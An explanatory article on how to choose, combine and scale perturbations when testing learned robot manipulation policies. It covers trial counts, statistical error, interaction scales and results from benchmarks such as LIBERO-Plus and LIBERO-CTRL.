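# Choosing which perturbations to combine, and how severe to make them, when testing robot policies

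## Perturbation tests and the cost of testing every combination

A perturbation test measures how often a robot still completes a task after an evaluator changes the conditions. The evaluator might move a camera, dim a lamp, start the arm from an unfamiliar position or reword the instruction, then compare the results with the robot's record under standard conditions. These tests matter most for robots that run on learned control programs. An engineer who programs an arm to weld a seam knows which positions the program was written for. When a program is learned from examples, nobody has written down its assumptions. They depend on the range of scenes in those examples, and evaluators find them mainly by running trials.

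Roboticists call the learned program a policy. It takes in camera images, the robot's state (such as its joint angles) and usually an instruction in words, and outputs movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) represents a policy as a distribution π(A_t | o_t), which produces a "chunk" A_t of the next several actions given the observation o_t at time t. Many policies learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task by remote control, dozens to thousands of times, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces what they did.

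A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy made by fine-tuning a vision-language model to output robot actions. The original model has learned to relate images to text from web data, and fine-tuning is meant to carry its knowledge of objects and words over to physical control. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reserves the term for systems that generate control commands directly, which excludes those that only choose among ready-made skills. Kadam and Parsa report that most recent VLAs have between three and seven billion parameters, and that robot datasets have historically been several orders of magnitude smaller than web data. A VLA may therefore recognise a mug in almost any picture but have trained on reaching for mugs in only a few arrangements.

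### Trials, families, severities and cells

A trial is one run of a policy under one set of conditions. The operator lays out the objects, puts the arm in its starting position, gives the instruction, and lets the policy act until it finishes or time runs out. In simulation, a program checks whether the objects have reached the goal state. On hardware, a person usually judges the outcome, and people disagree. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice from a cup into a sink, hesitated, and then tipped the cup over on the table. Two of the three observers called it a failure and the third called it a success.

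The evaluator can score progress rather than only success or failure, which distinguishes a policy that nearly succeeds from one that does nothing. For the task of standing a cup upright, *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave 0.5 for moving to within 10 cm of the cup, 1.5 for touching its rim, 2 for grabbing it and 3 for setting it upright.

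A perturbation family is one kind of change to the test conditions, such as camera pose or lighting. Severity is the size of the change within a family, on a scale that the evaluator states. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three severities for camera pose, from a shift of at most 1 cm and 5 degrees to one of at most 5 cm and 15 degrees. The nominal condition has no perturbation. A cell is one combination of families, each at one severity, such as the strongest camera shift and the mildest lighting change with everything else nominal. A single-family test perturbs one family at a time, and a crossed test perturbs two or more together.

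### Why the standard score no longer separates policies

LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, is the most widely reported VLA benchmark. It contains 130 tasks, of which the usual protocol takes 40, in four suites of ten. As *DIVA* (2026) describes them, three suites vary the spatial relation that identifies the target, the object, and the goal, while the fourth strings several manipulations together. Evaluators normally run 50 trials per task, or 2,000 per policy. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported LIBERO results, by the count of Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*

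Scores on the standard tasks are now close to the maximum. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly released systems, whose average scores ranged from 96.5% to 98.1%, a spread of 1.58 points. On LIBERO-Plus, a perturbed version of the same tasks, the spread was 14.62 points, and the system with the lowest standard score lost the least. Chen and colleagues found two policies that each scored 95.00% on unperturbed tasks but 57.38% and 49.67% when the tasks were perturbed.

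A policy can score highly on LIBERO without reading its instructions. Jiang and colleagues built a deliberately small model of about 90 million parameters, gave it a task number instead of a written instruction, and recorded scores between 92.4% and 100% on the four suites. They conclude, rightly it seems, that a high score alone is weak evidence of capability, although a capable policy will also score well.

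### Counting the cells

If the nominal condition cannot rank policies, they can be tested under perturbations instead, but testing every combination would take too long on a real robot. LIBERO-Plus has seven families of perturbation, which *WAMotor* (2026) lists as camera viewpoint, the robot's initial state, the instruction, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout. If each family is either absent or present at one of three severities, it has four settings, and the seven families make 4^7 = 16,384 combinations. Liao and colleagues needed roughly one minute per trial on a real arm, including the time to reset the scene. At that rate, a single trial of every combination would take about 273 hours, or almost seven working weeks, for one policy on one task.

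The number of cells varies with how many families are perturbed. For exactly k of the seven families, it is the number of ways to choose k families multiplied by 3^k, because each perturbed family has three possible severities.

| Families perturbed together | Cells | Hours at 20 one-minute trials per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nominal) | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 21 | 7 |
| 2 | 189 | 63 |
| 3 | 945 | 315 |
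| 4 | 2,835 | 945 |
| 5 | 5,103 | 1,701 |
| 6 | 5,103 | 1,701 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 729 |

Testing each perturbation family on its own fits into one working day. Testing every pair (21 pairs, with nine severity combinations each) takes 63 hours, and comparing two policies doubles that. In the full grid of combinations, three quarters of the cells have five or more families perturbed at once, and a mediocre policy will fail in many of those.

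Simulation makes it possible to run more trials, but still not enough to test every combination. Chen and colleagues ran 13,200 perturbed trials per policy to cover 22 perturbations at three severities, one perturbation at a time. If each perturbation could be either absent or at one of the three severities, there would be 4^22 combinations, or about 18 trillion.

### What 20 trials can resolve

The table assumes 20 trials per cell because a success rate from a few runs is a rough estimate. If a policy succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, the observed rate over n trials has a binomial standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.5 and n = 20, this is √(0.25/20) = 0.112, or about 11 percentage points. If an evaluator repeated the 20-trial test many times on this policy, about three in four results would fall between 40% and 60%, and about one in 25 would be 25% or lower,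 or 75% or higher.

Comparisons between cells are less precise. The difference between two such cells has a standard error of about 16 points, so a fall from 50% to 35%, or three fewer successes in 20 trials, is within ordinary scatter. An interaction is the part of a combined effect that the separate effects do not predict. Estimating one for a pair of families requires comparing four cells (neither family, each alone, both together), which raises the standard error to about 22 points. Halving any of these errors takes four times as many trials. The 63-hour plan therefore covers every pair but measures hardly any of the interactions well, at least if the evaluator analyses each cell in isolation. Pooling trials from many cells in one statistical model recovers much of the lost precision, provided the evaluator has chosen the cells with that model in mind.

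The formula is also misleading for success rates near 0% and 100%. Twenty successes in 20 trials give a standard error of zero, which would imply certainty. *Mulligan* (2026) instead uses the Wilson score interval, which still gives a sensible range at these extremes. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 100%.

Few published tests are large enough to avoid these problems. According to Liao and colleagues, real-robot evaluations usually use fewer than 15 trials per task. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at Toyota Research Institute ran 50 trials per task, policy and condition on hardware and about 200 in simulation. At a 50% success rate, the standard errors are roughly 7 and 3.5 percentage points, respectively. The team also warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical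 noise", a phrase highlighted in the survey of evaluation practice in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). The audit by Jiang and colleagues gives this warning some support, finding that only 19.8% of claims to have beaten the previous best on LIBERO can be shown to be statistically significant from the published scores. The other claims are not all false, since average scores alone are often not enough to determine significance.

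### How evaluators cut the number of cells

Most evaluators vary one family of perturbations at a time, which takes relatively few trials and shows which change caused a drop in success. Some also test one condition that applies every perturbation at once. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) do both. Their simulation benchmark has 28 tasks for one-armed and two-armed robots and 19 perturbation conditions: 11 changes to appearance or camera, four to the instruction, three to object sizes or starting poses, and one, named "All", that combines them. They trained two kinds of policy on unperturbed demonstrations and ran 200 trials for each task under each perturbation. They then repeated a small part of the sweep on a real arm, testing one policy on five tasks under six single perturbations and the unperturbed condition, with 20 trials each. None of these 700 hardware trials combined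 perturbations.

The plan leaves many combinations between one perturbation and all of them untested. If a policy scores low under "All", the evaluator cannot tell whether the cause is one family, two families that are harmless separately but not together, or the number of changes. The "All" score may also fail to distinguish good policies from bad ones. Average nominal success in Morgan and colleagues' tests was between 12.6% and 44.5%, depending on policy and robot, so scores could not fall far before nearly every trial failed.

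In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) test six perturbation families separately and then together, using identical starting states and perturbation values. They find that up to 34.5% of the matched cases change outcome. They acknowledge that the combined condition cannot identify which smaller group of families causes a given change.

Random sampling is the other common shortcut. The evaluator draws at random from all possible configurations and reports the average success rate. This average is an unbiased estimate of the success rate across all configurations, and the method needs no assumptions about how families combine. But Liao and colleagues point out that a small random sample can land by chance in an easy or a hard region, and that a single average doesn't show where the failures are. Their own method, which chooses each trial based on earlier ones, typically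 saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100. Random sampling would also reveal little directly about how pairs combine in the seven-family grid. A cell drawn uniformly has more than five families perturbed on average, and 100 random trials would include only about one cell with exactly two families perturbed.

### Controlling the conditions that nobody meant to change

All these plans assume that two cells differ only in the evaluator's perturbation, which takes work to ensure on hardware. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the lab was reorganised, they ran it again from the same starting arrangements, and it failed all eight trials. A policy that still succeeded 65% of the time would fail all eight about once in 4,400 attempts, so something in the room had almost certainly changed, which they noticed only because they had kept the starting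 arrangements fixed.

Because of cases like this one, they recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write down the success criteria beforehand and that someone else score the runs. The operator should match starting arrangements with image overlays or marks on the table. When comparing policies, the evaluator should alternate them within one session without knowing which is running, and should report counts as well as percentages. *Mulligan* follows the same rules and cautions that, because of day-to-day drift, success rates are comparable within a round of testing but not directly between rounds. In *CLIFT* (2026), every model runs from the same fixed set of layouts, so that differences in success don't come from lucky starting conditions.

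Matching also takes fewer trials than using two independent samples. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to distinguish two policies that differ by 20 points, though the exact number depends on how often the policies disagree.

An evaluator who runs all the camera cells on Monday and all the lighting cells on Tuesday cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the perturbation family or the day. Mixing the cells within each session, with nominal trials scattered among them, guards against this but requires more changes to the set-up.

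### The order of decisions

An evaluator with a limited budget makes a series of choices, each of which narrows the next. The first is the hypothesis to test. The evaluator may want to estimate the average success rate in deployment, find the worst condition, or test whether a policy copes with combinations it did not meet in training, and these goals require different trials. The evaluator then chooses the perturbation families, each of which multiplies the number of cells in the grid above by four, and then their severities. Changes too mild to cause failures, or so strong that every trial fails, yield almost no information. Only then can the evaluator choose which cells to test, either by a fixed plan or one at a time as results arrive. The order of trials has to balance protection against drift with the labour of moving cameras and lamps.

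Finally, the evaluator has to choose a stopping rule before the first trial. Someone who runs an ordinary significance test after every trial, and stops as soon as the difference is significant, will report differences that do not exist far more often than the stated error rate.

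## Stating what separates a robust policy from an interpolating one

A policy that copes with a moved camera, and separately with a dimmer lamp, may still fail when both change at once. But two perturbations together usually lower success more than either alone, even for a very good policy, so a low score under the pair proves little by itself. The evaluator has to compare that score with a prediction based on tests of each perturbation alone, and to know which of the conditions appeared in training.

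### Three kinds of generalisation

Researchers use "generalisation" for three different abilities. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested each separately in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*. They trained image models to identify properties such as shape, size and colour, and withheld certain pictures from training. To test interpolation, they withheld values inside the trained range, such as medium sizes when the models had seen small and large ones. To test composition, they withheld combinations, so the models might see small hearts and large squares in training, then large hearts and small squares in the test. To test extrapolation, they withheld one end of the range, such as all large objects.

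Suppose a robot policy has trained with the camera at 0 and 10 degrees from its standard position, and with the lamp at full and half brightness, but never with the camera moved and the lamp dimmed together. A test at 5 degrees measures interpolation, a test at 10 degrees and half brightness measures composition, and a test at 20 degrees measures extrapolation. If the evaluator combines 20 degrees with half brightness, a failure could come from the new angle or from the combination.

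Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models by 17 methods, and all of them struggled when a property lay outside the trained range. The models tended to predict a value inside the range for that property, but they usually still predicted the others correctly. If robot policies behave the same way, a policy tested with the camera at 20 degrees would act as though it were at 10 and reach slightly to one side. A single-family test would catch that error, but it would not show what happens when two properties are unfamiliar at once.

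An interpolating policy succeeds at the values of each perturbation family used in training, and at values between them, but fails on combinations that were not in its training. A robust policy performs at least as well on combinations as one would predict from its results on single families.

### What the training data covered

The same cell can test interpolation in one policy and extrapolation in another. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with about 7.5 billion parameters, on more than 20,000 simulated trajectories. These varied the objects, backgrounds, lighting, camera views, instructions and image noise. The policy's success under camera perturbations rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but the training views differed from the test views by only 5 degrees on a sphere around the scene, so the higher score mostly reflects performance near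 trained views. The new data did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success when that pose was perturbed rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

Fei and colleagues generated these trajectories one family at a time. The resulting policy may therefore have been trained on six families but never on two combined, so there is reason to suspect that it interpolates. Their benchmark also scores the policy family by family, and those scores cannot show whether it is robust or only interpolating.

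A policy that succeeds under a condition held out of training may still be interpolating. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained a real robot on demonstrations filmed by several cameras at once, then tested it with a camera in a new position. Such a test measures interpolation if the new position is between the training cameras, and extrapolation if it is beyond them all. The paper also masked the robot's wrist camera during training and testing. Moving the scene camera doesn't change the wrist view, so a policy that can use the wrist camera could score well on a camera perturbation test by relying on it.

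Coverage also depends on which values occurred together. Large robot datasets combine many smaller ones, and *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces some failures to the limited variety within each part. If all the objects in one part share a colour, a policy can learn to respond to the colour and ignore the object. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this problem by fine-tuning six policies on simulated tasks in which each colour always went with one object. They then requested a new combination of familiar colours and objects, such as a blue cup, in a scene that held only a blue star and a red cup. All six policies followed the colour more often than the object. For π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, colour accounted for about 79% of the errors that followed one or the other.

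Evaluators often cannot inspect everything a policy trained on. They can ask the developer, examine the fine-tuning data (usually much smaller than the rest), or fine-tune the policy themselves on demonstrations whose conditions they have recorded. Otherwise they have to guess, and it helps to write the guess down before testing, marking each pair of perturbation families as seen together, seen only separately, or unknown.

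### Predicting a pair from its parts

Let s00 be the nominal success rate, s10 and s01 the rates with only one family perturbed, and s11 the rate with both perturbed. Whether a pair shows an interaction depends on how the evaluator predicts s11 from the other three rates. In *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, Walter and Belo (2023) define three ways to make this prediction for medical trials that test two treatments at once, and the same arithmetic applies to pairs of perturbations.

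Suppose a policy succeeds in 95% of nominal trials and in 80% of trials with either family perturbed alone.

| Scale | Prediction if there is no interaction | Predicted s11 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | s10 + s01 − s00 | 0.65 |
| Multiplicative | s10 × s01 / s00 | 0.67 |
| Log-odds | odds10 × odds01 / odds00, converted back to a rate | 0.46 |

On the additive scale, each family removes 15 percentage points, so together they remove 30, leaving a predicted success rate of 0.65. On the multiplicative scale, each family multiplies the success rate by 0.84, so the prediction for the pair is 0.95 × 0.84 × 0.84 = 0.67. The log-odds scale uses the odds of success, p/(1 − p), which are 19 at a success rate of 0.95 and 4 at 0.80. The predicted odds for the pair are 4 × 4/19 = 0.84, which corresponds to a success rate of 0.46.

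Suppose the policy succeeds in half the trials with both families perturbed. That is 15 points below the additive prediction and about a quarter below the multiplicative one, but 4 points above the log-odds prediction. Depending on the scale, the evaluator could truthfully report that the perturbations make each other worse or that they partly offset each other. When both families affect success, a lack of interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another, as Walter and Belo point out.

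### When each scale is the right one

The additive scale suits deployment decisions because it counts failures. A warehouse operator can use a difference between rates to estimate how many more packages a robot will drop on days when a camera has slipped and a lamp has failed. Medical researchers generally accept the additive scale for public health questions for the same reason, according to *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders. The scale fails as a prediction rule when the separate effects are large. If two perturbation families each cut success from 95% to 40%, adding their effects predicts a success rate of −15% for the combination.

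The multiplicative scale fits a process with successive stages, such as finding a cup and then grasping it. If moving the camera makes a fixed fraction of searches fail, and changing the arm's starting pose makes a fixed fraction of grasps fail, the fraction of successes that survives both changes is the product of the fractions that survive each one. *Annual Research Review* recommends this scale for disorders that develop in stages. The evaluator must multiply success rates rather than failure rates. In the example, failure rises from 5% to 20% under each family, a factor of four. Applying that factor twice predicts 80% failure, or only 20% success. The additive and log-odds predictions are the same whether the evaluator counts successes or failures.

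The log-odds scale suits statistical models that pool many cells, because its predictions always stay between 0 and 1. It corresponds to a policy with a safety margin that each perturbation reduces by a fixed amount. However, its predictions are sensitive to the nominal rate when that rate is near 100%. If the nominal rate in the example were 99% instead of 95%, the log-odds prediction for the pair would fall from 0.46 to 0.14, while the additive and multiplicative predictions would fall only to 0.61 and 0.65. Twenty nominal trials are too few to distinguish 95% from 99%. *Distributional interaction* shows a similar problem in epidemiology, where an interaction calculated from odds ratios depends partly on the baseline risk and on the strength of the separate effects.

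An interaction that reverses the direction of an effect appears on every scale. For example, dimming the lamp might lower success with the camera in its usual place but raise it with the camera moved.

The multiplicative scale is probably the best default for deciding whether a policy can handle combinations, because manipulation tasks have stages and the prediction can't become negative or change greatly with a small error in the nominal rate. The evaluator can still fit a log-odds model to the data, as long as they convert its results back to success rates for the comparison.

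### Fifteen pairs in LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues measured OpenVLA-OFT's success under six of the benchmark's seven perturbation families, alone and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 simulated trials per condition. They left out the seventh, reworded instructions, because the policy's apparent tolerance of them was misleading. Its success on one suite of tasks hardly changed even when the instruction was blank.

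Their measure of interaction starts from the successful trials. Imagine pooling the successes from the four conditions of a pair and drawing one at random. The gap Δ is the covariance between the presence of one perturbation and the presence of the other in that draw. With T for the sum of the four success rates,

Δ = s11/T − (s10 + s11)(s01 + s11)/T².

Putting both terms over T² and multiplying out, most of the products cancel, which leaves

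Δ = (s11·s00 − s10·s01)/T².

The gap is therefore zero exactly when s11·s00 = s10·s01, which is the condition for no interaction on the multiplicative scale. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because it is divided by T², and T varies with how damaging the perturbations are. The ratio of the measured rate to the multiplicative prediction is easier to interpret.

The table compares some of their measured rates with the three predictions, using the policy's nominal rate of 97.1%. All figures are percentages.

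| Pair | Measured | Additive | Multiplicative | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and lighting | 57.2 | 56.8 | 60.7 | 25.8 |
| Background and noise | 51.1 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 31.1 |
| Background and camera | 37.7 | 46.0 | 50.6 | 19.4 |
| Lighting and starting pose | 29.7 | 24.1 | 33.1 | 8.1 |
| Camera and starting pose | 19.1 | −0.7 | 23.1 | 2.5 |

All 15 pairs fall below the multiplicative prediction, with ratios from 0.75 to 0.94. The average ratio is 0.85, so OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under pairs is about 15% lower than it would be if the separate losses multiplied. All 15 pairs are above the log-odds prediction, while seven are below the additive prediction and eight are above it. The measurements don't support the broader conclusion of Fei and colleagues that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable", which they base on the consistently negative gap from the multiplicative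 prediction.

They tested each gap with a chi-squared test, which compares the number of successes in the four conditions with the numbers expected if the two perturbations were independent among successes. Twelve of the 15 pairs had p-values below 0.05. The exceptions were lighting paired with layout, background or starting pose. Five pairs remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 15 tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.0033.

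The test is cautious in one respect, since it uses only the successes and ignores the fixed number of trials. If the trials are independent, a comparison based on the binomial errors of the four rates gives all 15 pairs a p-value below 0.05. The trials may not be fully independent, because trials of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because every pair deviates in the same direction.

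### Matched outcomes in LIBERO-CTRL

Average success rates do not show which starting states fail. In the example above, each family alone fails 20% of the time. If the same starting states fail in both tests, 80% pass both, but if completely different states fail, only 60% do. Sawada and Kasahara's matched test, LIBERO-CTRL, measures this overlap and the effect of combining the perturbations.

Sawada and Kasahara tested six policies, ranging from 680,000 to 7.5 billion parameters. They took ten starting states from each of the 40 standard LIBERO tasks, for 400 configurations, and assigned each one fixed perturbation values in six families: camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, how accurately the arm carries out commands, and wording. At each of three severities, every policy attempted every configuration seven times, once under each family alone and once under all six together.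 Each policy also ran 2,000 nominal trials, bringing the total to 62,400.

They compare three numbers. S_indep is the product of the six single-family success rates. S_conj (for "conjunction") is the share of configurations that succeed in all six single-family trials, and S_sim is the share that succeed with all six families perturbed simultaneously. The difference between the last and the first splits exactly in two:

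S_sim − S_indep = (S_conj − S_indep) + (S_sim − S_conj).

The first bracket measures whether the separate failures occur on the same configurations. For OpenVLA-OFT at the mildest severity it was +4.6 percentage points, so the failures overlapped more than independence would predict. Part of such overlap may not come from the perturbations. If a policy fails 5% of nominal trials and none of six perturbations harms it, S_indep is 0.95⁶, or 74%, because the product counts the nominal failures six times. S_conj is 95% if the same configurations fail each time.

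The second bracket measures the net change when the families act together, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. An emergent failure is a configuration that succeeds under every family alone but fails under all six together. A compensated success fails under at least one family alone but succeeds under all six together. For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle severity, 13.50% of configurations were emergent failures and 13.75% were compensated successes. More than a quarter of the configurations had therefore changed outcome, but S_sim and S_conj differed by only 0.25 points (95% confidence interval −6.0 to +6.5).

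The highest share of changed outcomes, 34.5%, came from the policy VLA-JEPA at the middle severity. There, emergent failures outnumbered compensated successes, and S_sim was 11 points below S_conj. At the mildest severity, VLA-JEPA failed only 13% of configurations with all six families perturbed, but three quarters of those failures were emergent, so someone looking for its weak points in the single-family results would have missed most of those failures. The confidence interval for S_sim − S_conj excluded zero in ten of the 18 combinations of policy and severity.

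Three of the policies choose actions partly at random, so Sawada and Kasahara reran all their perturbed trials with a new random seed. The rate of emergent failures changed by at most 2.25 points, and the rate of compensated successes by at most 2.75. The difference between the two rates was less stable, changing from −7 points to −3 for π0.5 at the middle severity.

This replication shows that the rates are repeatable, but individual outcomes could still be changing by chance. Suppose every configuration had a 97% chance of success under each single family and an 83% chance under all six, with each trial independent. About 14% of configurations would count as emergent failures and another 14% as compensated successes, and a second run would give nearly the same rates. Comparing two runs of the same condition, configuration by configuration, would show how many outcomes change by chance alone.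 The results for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA (29.0% changed at the mildest severity) are stronger evidence against chance, because neither policy draws its actions at random.

The matched outcomes also help with the earlier example, where half the trials succeed with both families perturbed. If the evaluator had run matched trials, the policy would have passed both single-family tests from at least 60% of starting states, so at least 10% of starting states must be emergent failures. This conclusion doesn't depend on a choice of scale, and it holds even though 50% is better than the log-odds prediction.

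LIBERO-CTRL tests each perturbation family alone and all six together, but none of the 56 possible groups of two to five families, so it cannot show which pairs are responsible for the emergent failures. It also can measure little once success is near zero. PredVLA, one of the policies tested, succeeded in at most 1.2% of trials with all six families perturbed, mainly because rewording the instruction was enough to make it fail.

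### When separately trained changes combine

The policies in LIBERO-Plus's pairwise test and in LIBERO-CTRL had learned from standard LIBERO demonstrations, without these perturbations. Both experiments therefore combine conditions that were largely unfamiliar individually. To test composition, the evaluator needs a policy that has trained on each change separately.

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, trained such policies to put a fork into a container with a real robot arm. They varied five factors one at a time (the type of fork, its position, the container, the table's height and the table's surface) and recorded ten demonstrations for each of 16 arrangements. They then tested pairs of changes that the policies had not seen together in training, nine for each of the ten pairs of factors. The policy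 succeeded in 59 of 90 trials when it was also trained on BridgeData V2, a large set of earlier robot demonstrations, and in 28 when it was not. A policy trained with BridgeData V2 but without variation in the new demonstrations succeeded in 22.

Success depended heavily on which changes were paired. Combinations that included a new type of fork succeeded in 32 of 36 trials, perhaps because the forks were much alike, and all other combinations in 27 of 54. The weakest pair, fork position and table height, succeeded in 2 of 9. Both change the grasp, so together they required a movement the robot had not been trained on. Pairs that included a purely visual change, to the table's surface, succeeded in 23 of 36 trials (64%), and the others in 36 of 54 (67%). The counts for these ten pairs therefore do not support Gao and colleagues' suggestion that composition is easier when at least one change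 is purely visual. The counts alone also do not establish that the changes interact, since some of them may have caused failures separately.

Covering pairs of values in training can greatly improve a policy's success on unseen tasks. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that placed one of four objects in one of four containers and then pressed one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. After training on four tasks that together included every object, container and button, the policy succeeded in 0.8% of trials on unseen tasks. Success rose to 24% with eight training tasks and 82% with 16. When they trained on a set of 16 chosen so that each pair of values appears exactly once, the policy reached 78.2% on the remaining tasks, compared with 78.6% overall for a policy trained on all 64.

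The policy had apparently learned the movements even when it failed. Fine-tuning with a single demonstration per task raised success on unseen combinations from 0.4% to 54.7%, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the policy had mostly failed to select the right skill. This test varied instructions, and disturbances such as a moved camera may have different effects. Large pretrained policies show a similar drop on recombined tasks. In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026), five of them succeeded in 86% to 98% of trials on trained tasks and averaged 8.5% to 39% over four kinds of new task. One of the four involves unseen objects, but leaving it out lowers every average.

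Composition is also harder when the right action for one change depends on the other. In *Factored Diffusion Policies*, Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated racing drones with a policy that adds separate corrections for the track and the gate size. The policy passed 87% of gates on combinations it had not trained on, but 37% when they altered the expert demonstrations so that the two factors interacted. The same network was unaffected by this alteration when it took in both factors jointly instead of adding the corrections.

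Some combinations are difficult for reasons outside the policy. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, found that a real robot could recombine horizontal and vertical shadow directions it had seen separately, but could not recombine a lamp's position and the direction the lamp pointed. A lamp on the left that points further left leaves the object in the dark. A policy that relies on cameras should not be expected to pass under those conditions, so a failure there is not evidence that the policy interpolates. The evaluator can check for such combinations by having a person attempt the task by remote control, using only the robot's camera images.

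### Two hypotheses with numbers

The evaluator can now state the question as a prediction about one quantity, the ratio of measured to predicted success for a pair:

ρ = (s11 × s00)/(s10 × s01).

**Robust policy:** ρ is at least 1 for every feasible pair, including pairs that training never covered.

An interpolating policy has a ρ close to 1 for perturbation pairs that appeared together in training, but 0.75 or less for pairs whose families appeared only separately.

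The value 0.75 is a choice, and the evaluator should fix it before testing. It matches the worst of the 15 pairs in LIBERO-Plus, and it lowers the predicted rate in the running example to about the 50% discussed above. A policy may also fall between the two hypotheses, as OpenVLA-OFT would with its average of 0.85.

The table gives predicted success rates for a policy with a nominal rate of 95% that succeeds in 80% of trials under each family alone. These rates are based on the assumptions that training never combined the families, that ρ for every pair is exactly 1 for the robust policy and exactly 0.75 for the interpolating policy, and that larger groups add no interactions beyond those of their pairs.

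| Families perturbed together | Robust policy | Interpolating policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 67% | 51% |
| 3 | 57% | 24% |
| 4 | 48% | 9% |
| 6 | 34% | less than 1% |

Single-family tests cannot distinguish the two policies, however many trials the evaluator runs. The gap in success rates is 17 points when two families are perturbed together and 33 points when three are. However, failures are harder to trace to a cause with three families perturbed. The wide gap at six families also depends on high success rates when each family is perturbed alone. If each family alone cut success to 50%, even the robust policy would succeed in only 2% of trials with all six perturbed.

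A low ρ on unseen pairs doesn't by itself establish the interpolation hypothesis, because those pairs may be harder. The evaluator also needs to test pairs that appeared together in training or, better, compare two copies of the policy fine-tuned on the same number of demonstrations, one with the families varied separately and the other with them varied together. If ρ is 0.75 for the first copy and close to 1 for the second on the same cells, the difference in training coverage is responsible. If the evaluator doesn't know what the policy was trained on, a low ρ still shows that the policy's single-family scores overstate how well it will handle combinations, but not why.

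## Choosing the families and putting severity on a scale

The ratio ρ only measures how a policy handles the perturbations the evaluator chose to combine. A list taken from whatever a simulator offers may include five kinds of blur but no loose camera mount. It is better to first list what changes from day to day where the robot will work, and then use a published taxonomy to find what is missing.

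### Drawing up the list

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines every change relative to a base task needed for the end application, such as putting a carrot on a plate. A change is visual if it alters the initial camera images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. A new tablecloth is only visual, but a higher table is both visual and behavioural. The three labels make seven combinations, which the taxonomy divides into 22 axes, such as viewpoint, object pose and rephrased instructions.

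However, the taxonomy covers only images, instructions and required movements, so it has no axis for a robot that carries out correct commands late or inaccurately. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of faults in the robot's hardware and set-up, has eleven axes, including camera calibration, control rate, table height and worn gripper pads. In this benchmark, training on visual perturbations did not help policies handle faults that left the camera images unchanged, a weakness that a list without control faults would miss.

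The evaluator can then group the candidates by where they act.

| Where the change acts | Examples | What can go wrong in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Blur, image noise, a shifted camera | A second camera still gives a normal view |
| Scene | Lighting, table height, extra objects | The task becomes impossible |
| Control | Delayed commands, motor error, starting pose | The arm starts where it cannot reach the object |
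| Instruction | Synonyms, longer wording, typing errors | The new wording asks for something else |

The groups help shorten a list that is too long. In 885 trials of three policies on a real arm, Gao and colleagues found that scores on different visual axes had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.02 for axes in different categories. One or two visual families might therefore stand in for the other visual families, though correlations from so few policies are weak evidence. The average correlation among purely semantic axes was −0.07, so a policy's tolerance of synonyms is a poor guide to whether it understands "the orange object".

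*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark, used a stricter rule, keeping a factor only if at least two earlier studies had reported it and it acted through a clear visual, spatial or control pathway. A clear pathway makes failures easier to explain. Maintenance records seem a better reason to include a family than the two-study requirement, which favours whatever benchmarks already include and would exclude a fault that is common at one site but rare in the literature.

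Some changes in the taxonomy alter the task itself, such as asking for the knife instead of the carrot. They belong in a study of generalisation but not in a list of perturbations, because the nominal success rate was measured on a different task. Running such a test before the perturbations is still useful, because it can show whether a policy ignores its instructions. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policies usually went for the original object. An evaluator would learn little from testing reworded instructions on a policy that behaves like this.

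### Checking that each perturbation is valid

Xiao and colleagues tried each candidate setting in the simulator and kept it only if it passed three checks. The setting had to change the intended property, the task had to remain physically possible, and the instruction, goal, required skill and success criteria had to keep their meaning. They ended up with 268 settings of 33 attributes.

A policy looks robust to a perturbation if the change is lost before the policy chooses an action. MINERVA, a policy with about half a million parameters, converts each instruction into a task number before it acts. A paraphrase produces the same number, so MINERVA would get a perfect score for tolerating new wording without processing the wording at all. Sawada and Kasahara excluded it from their main comparison for this reason.

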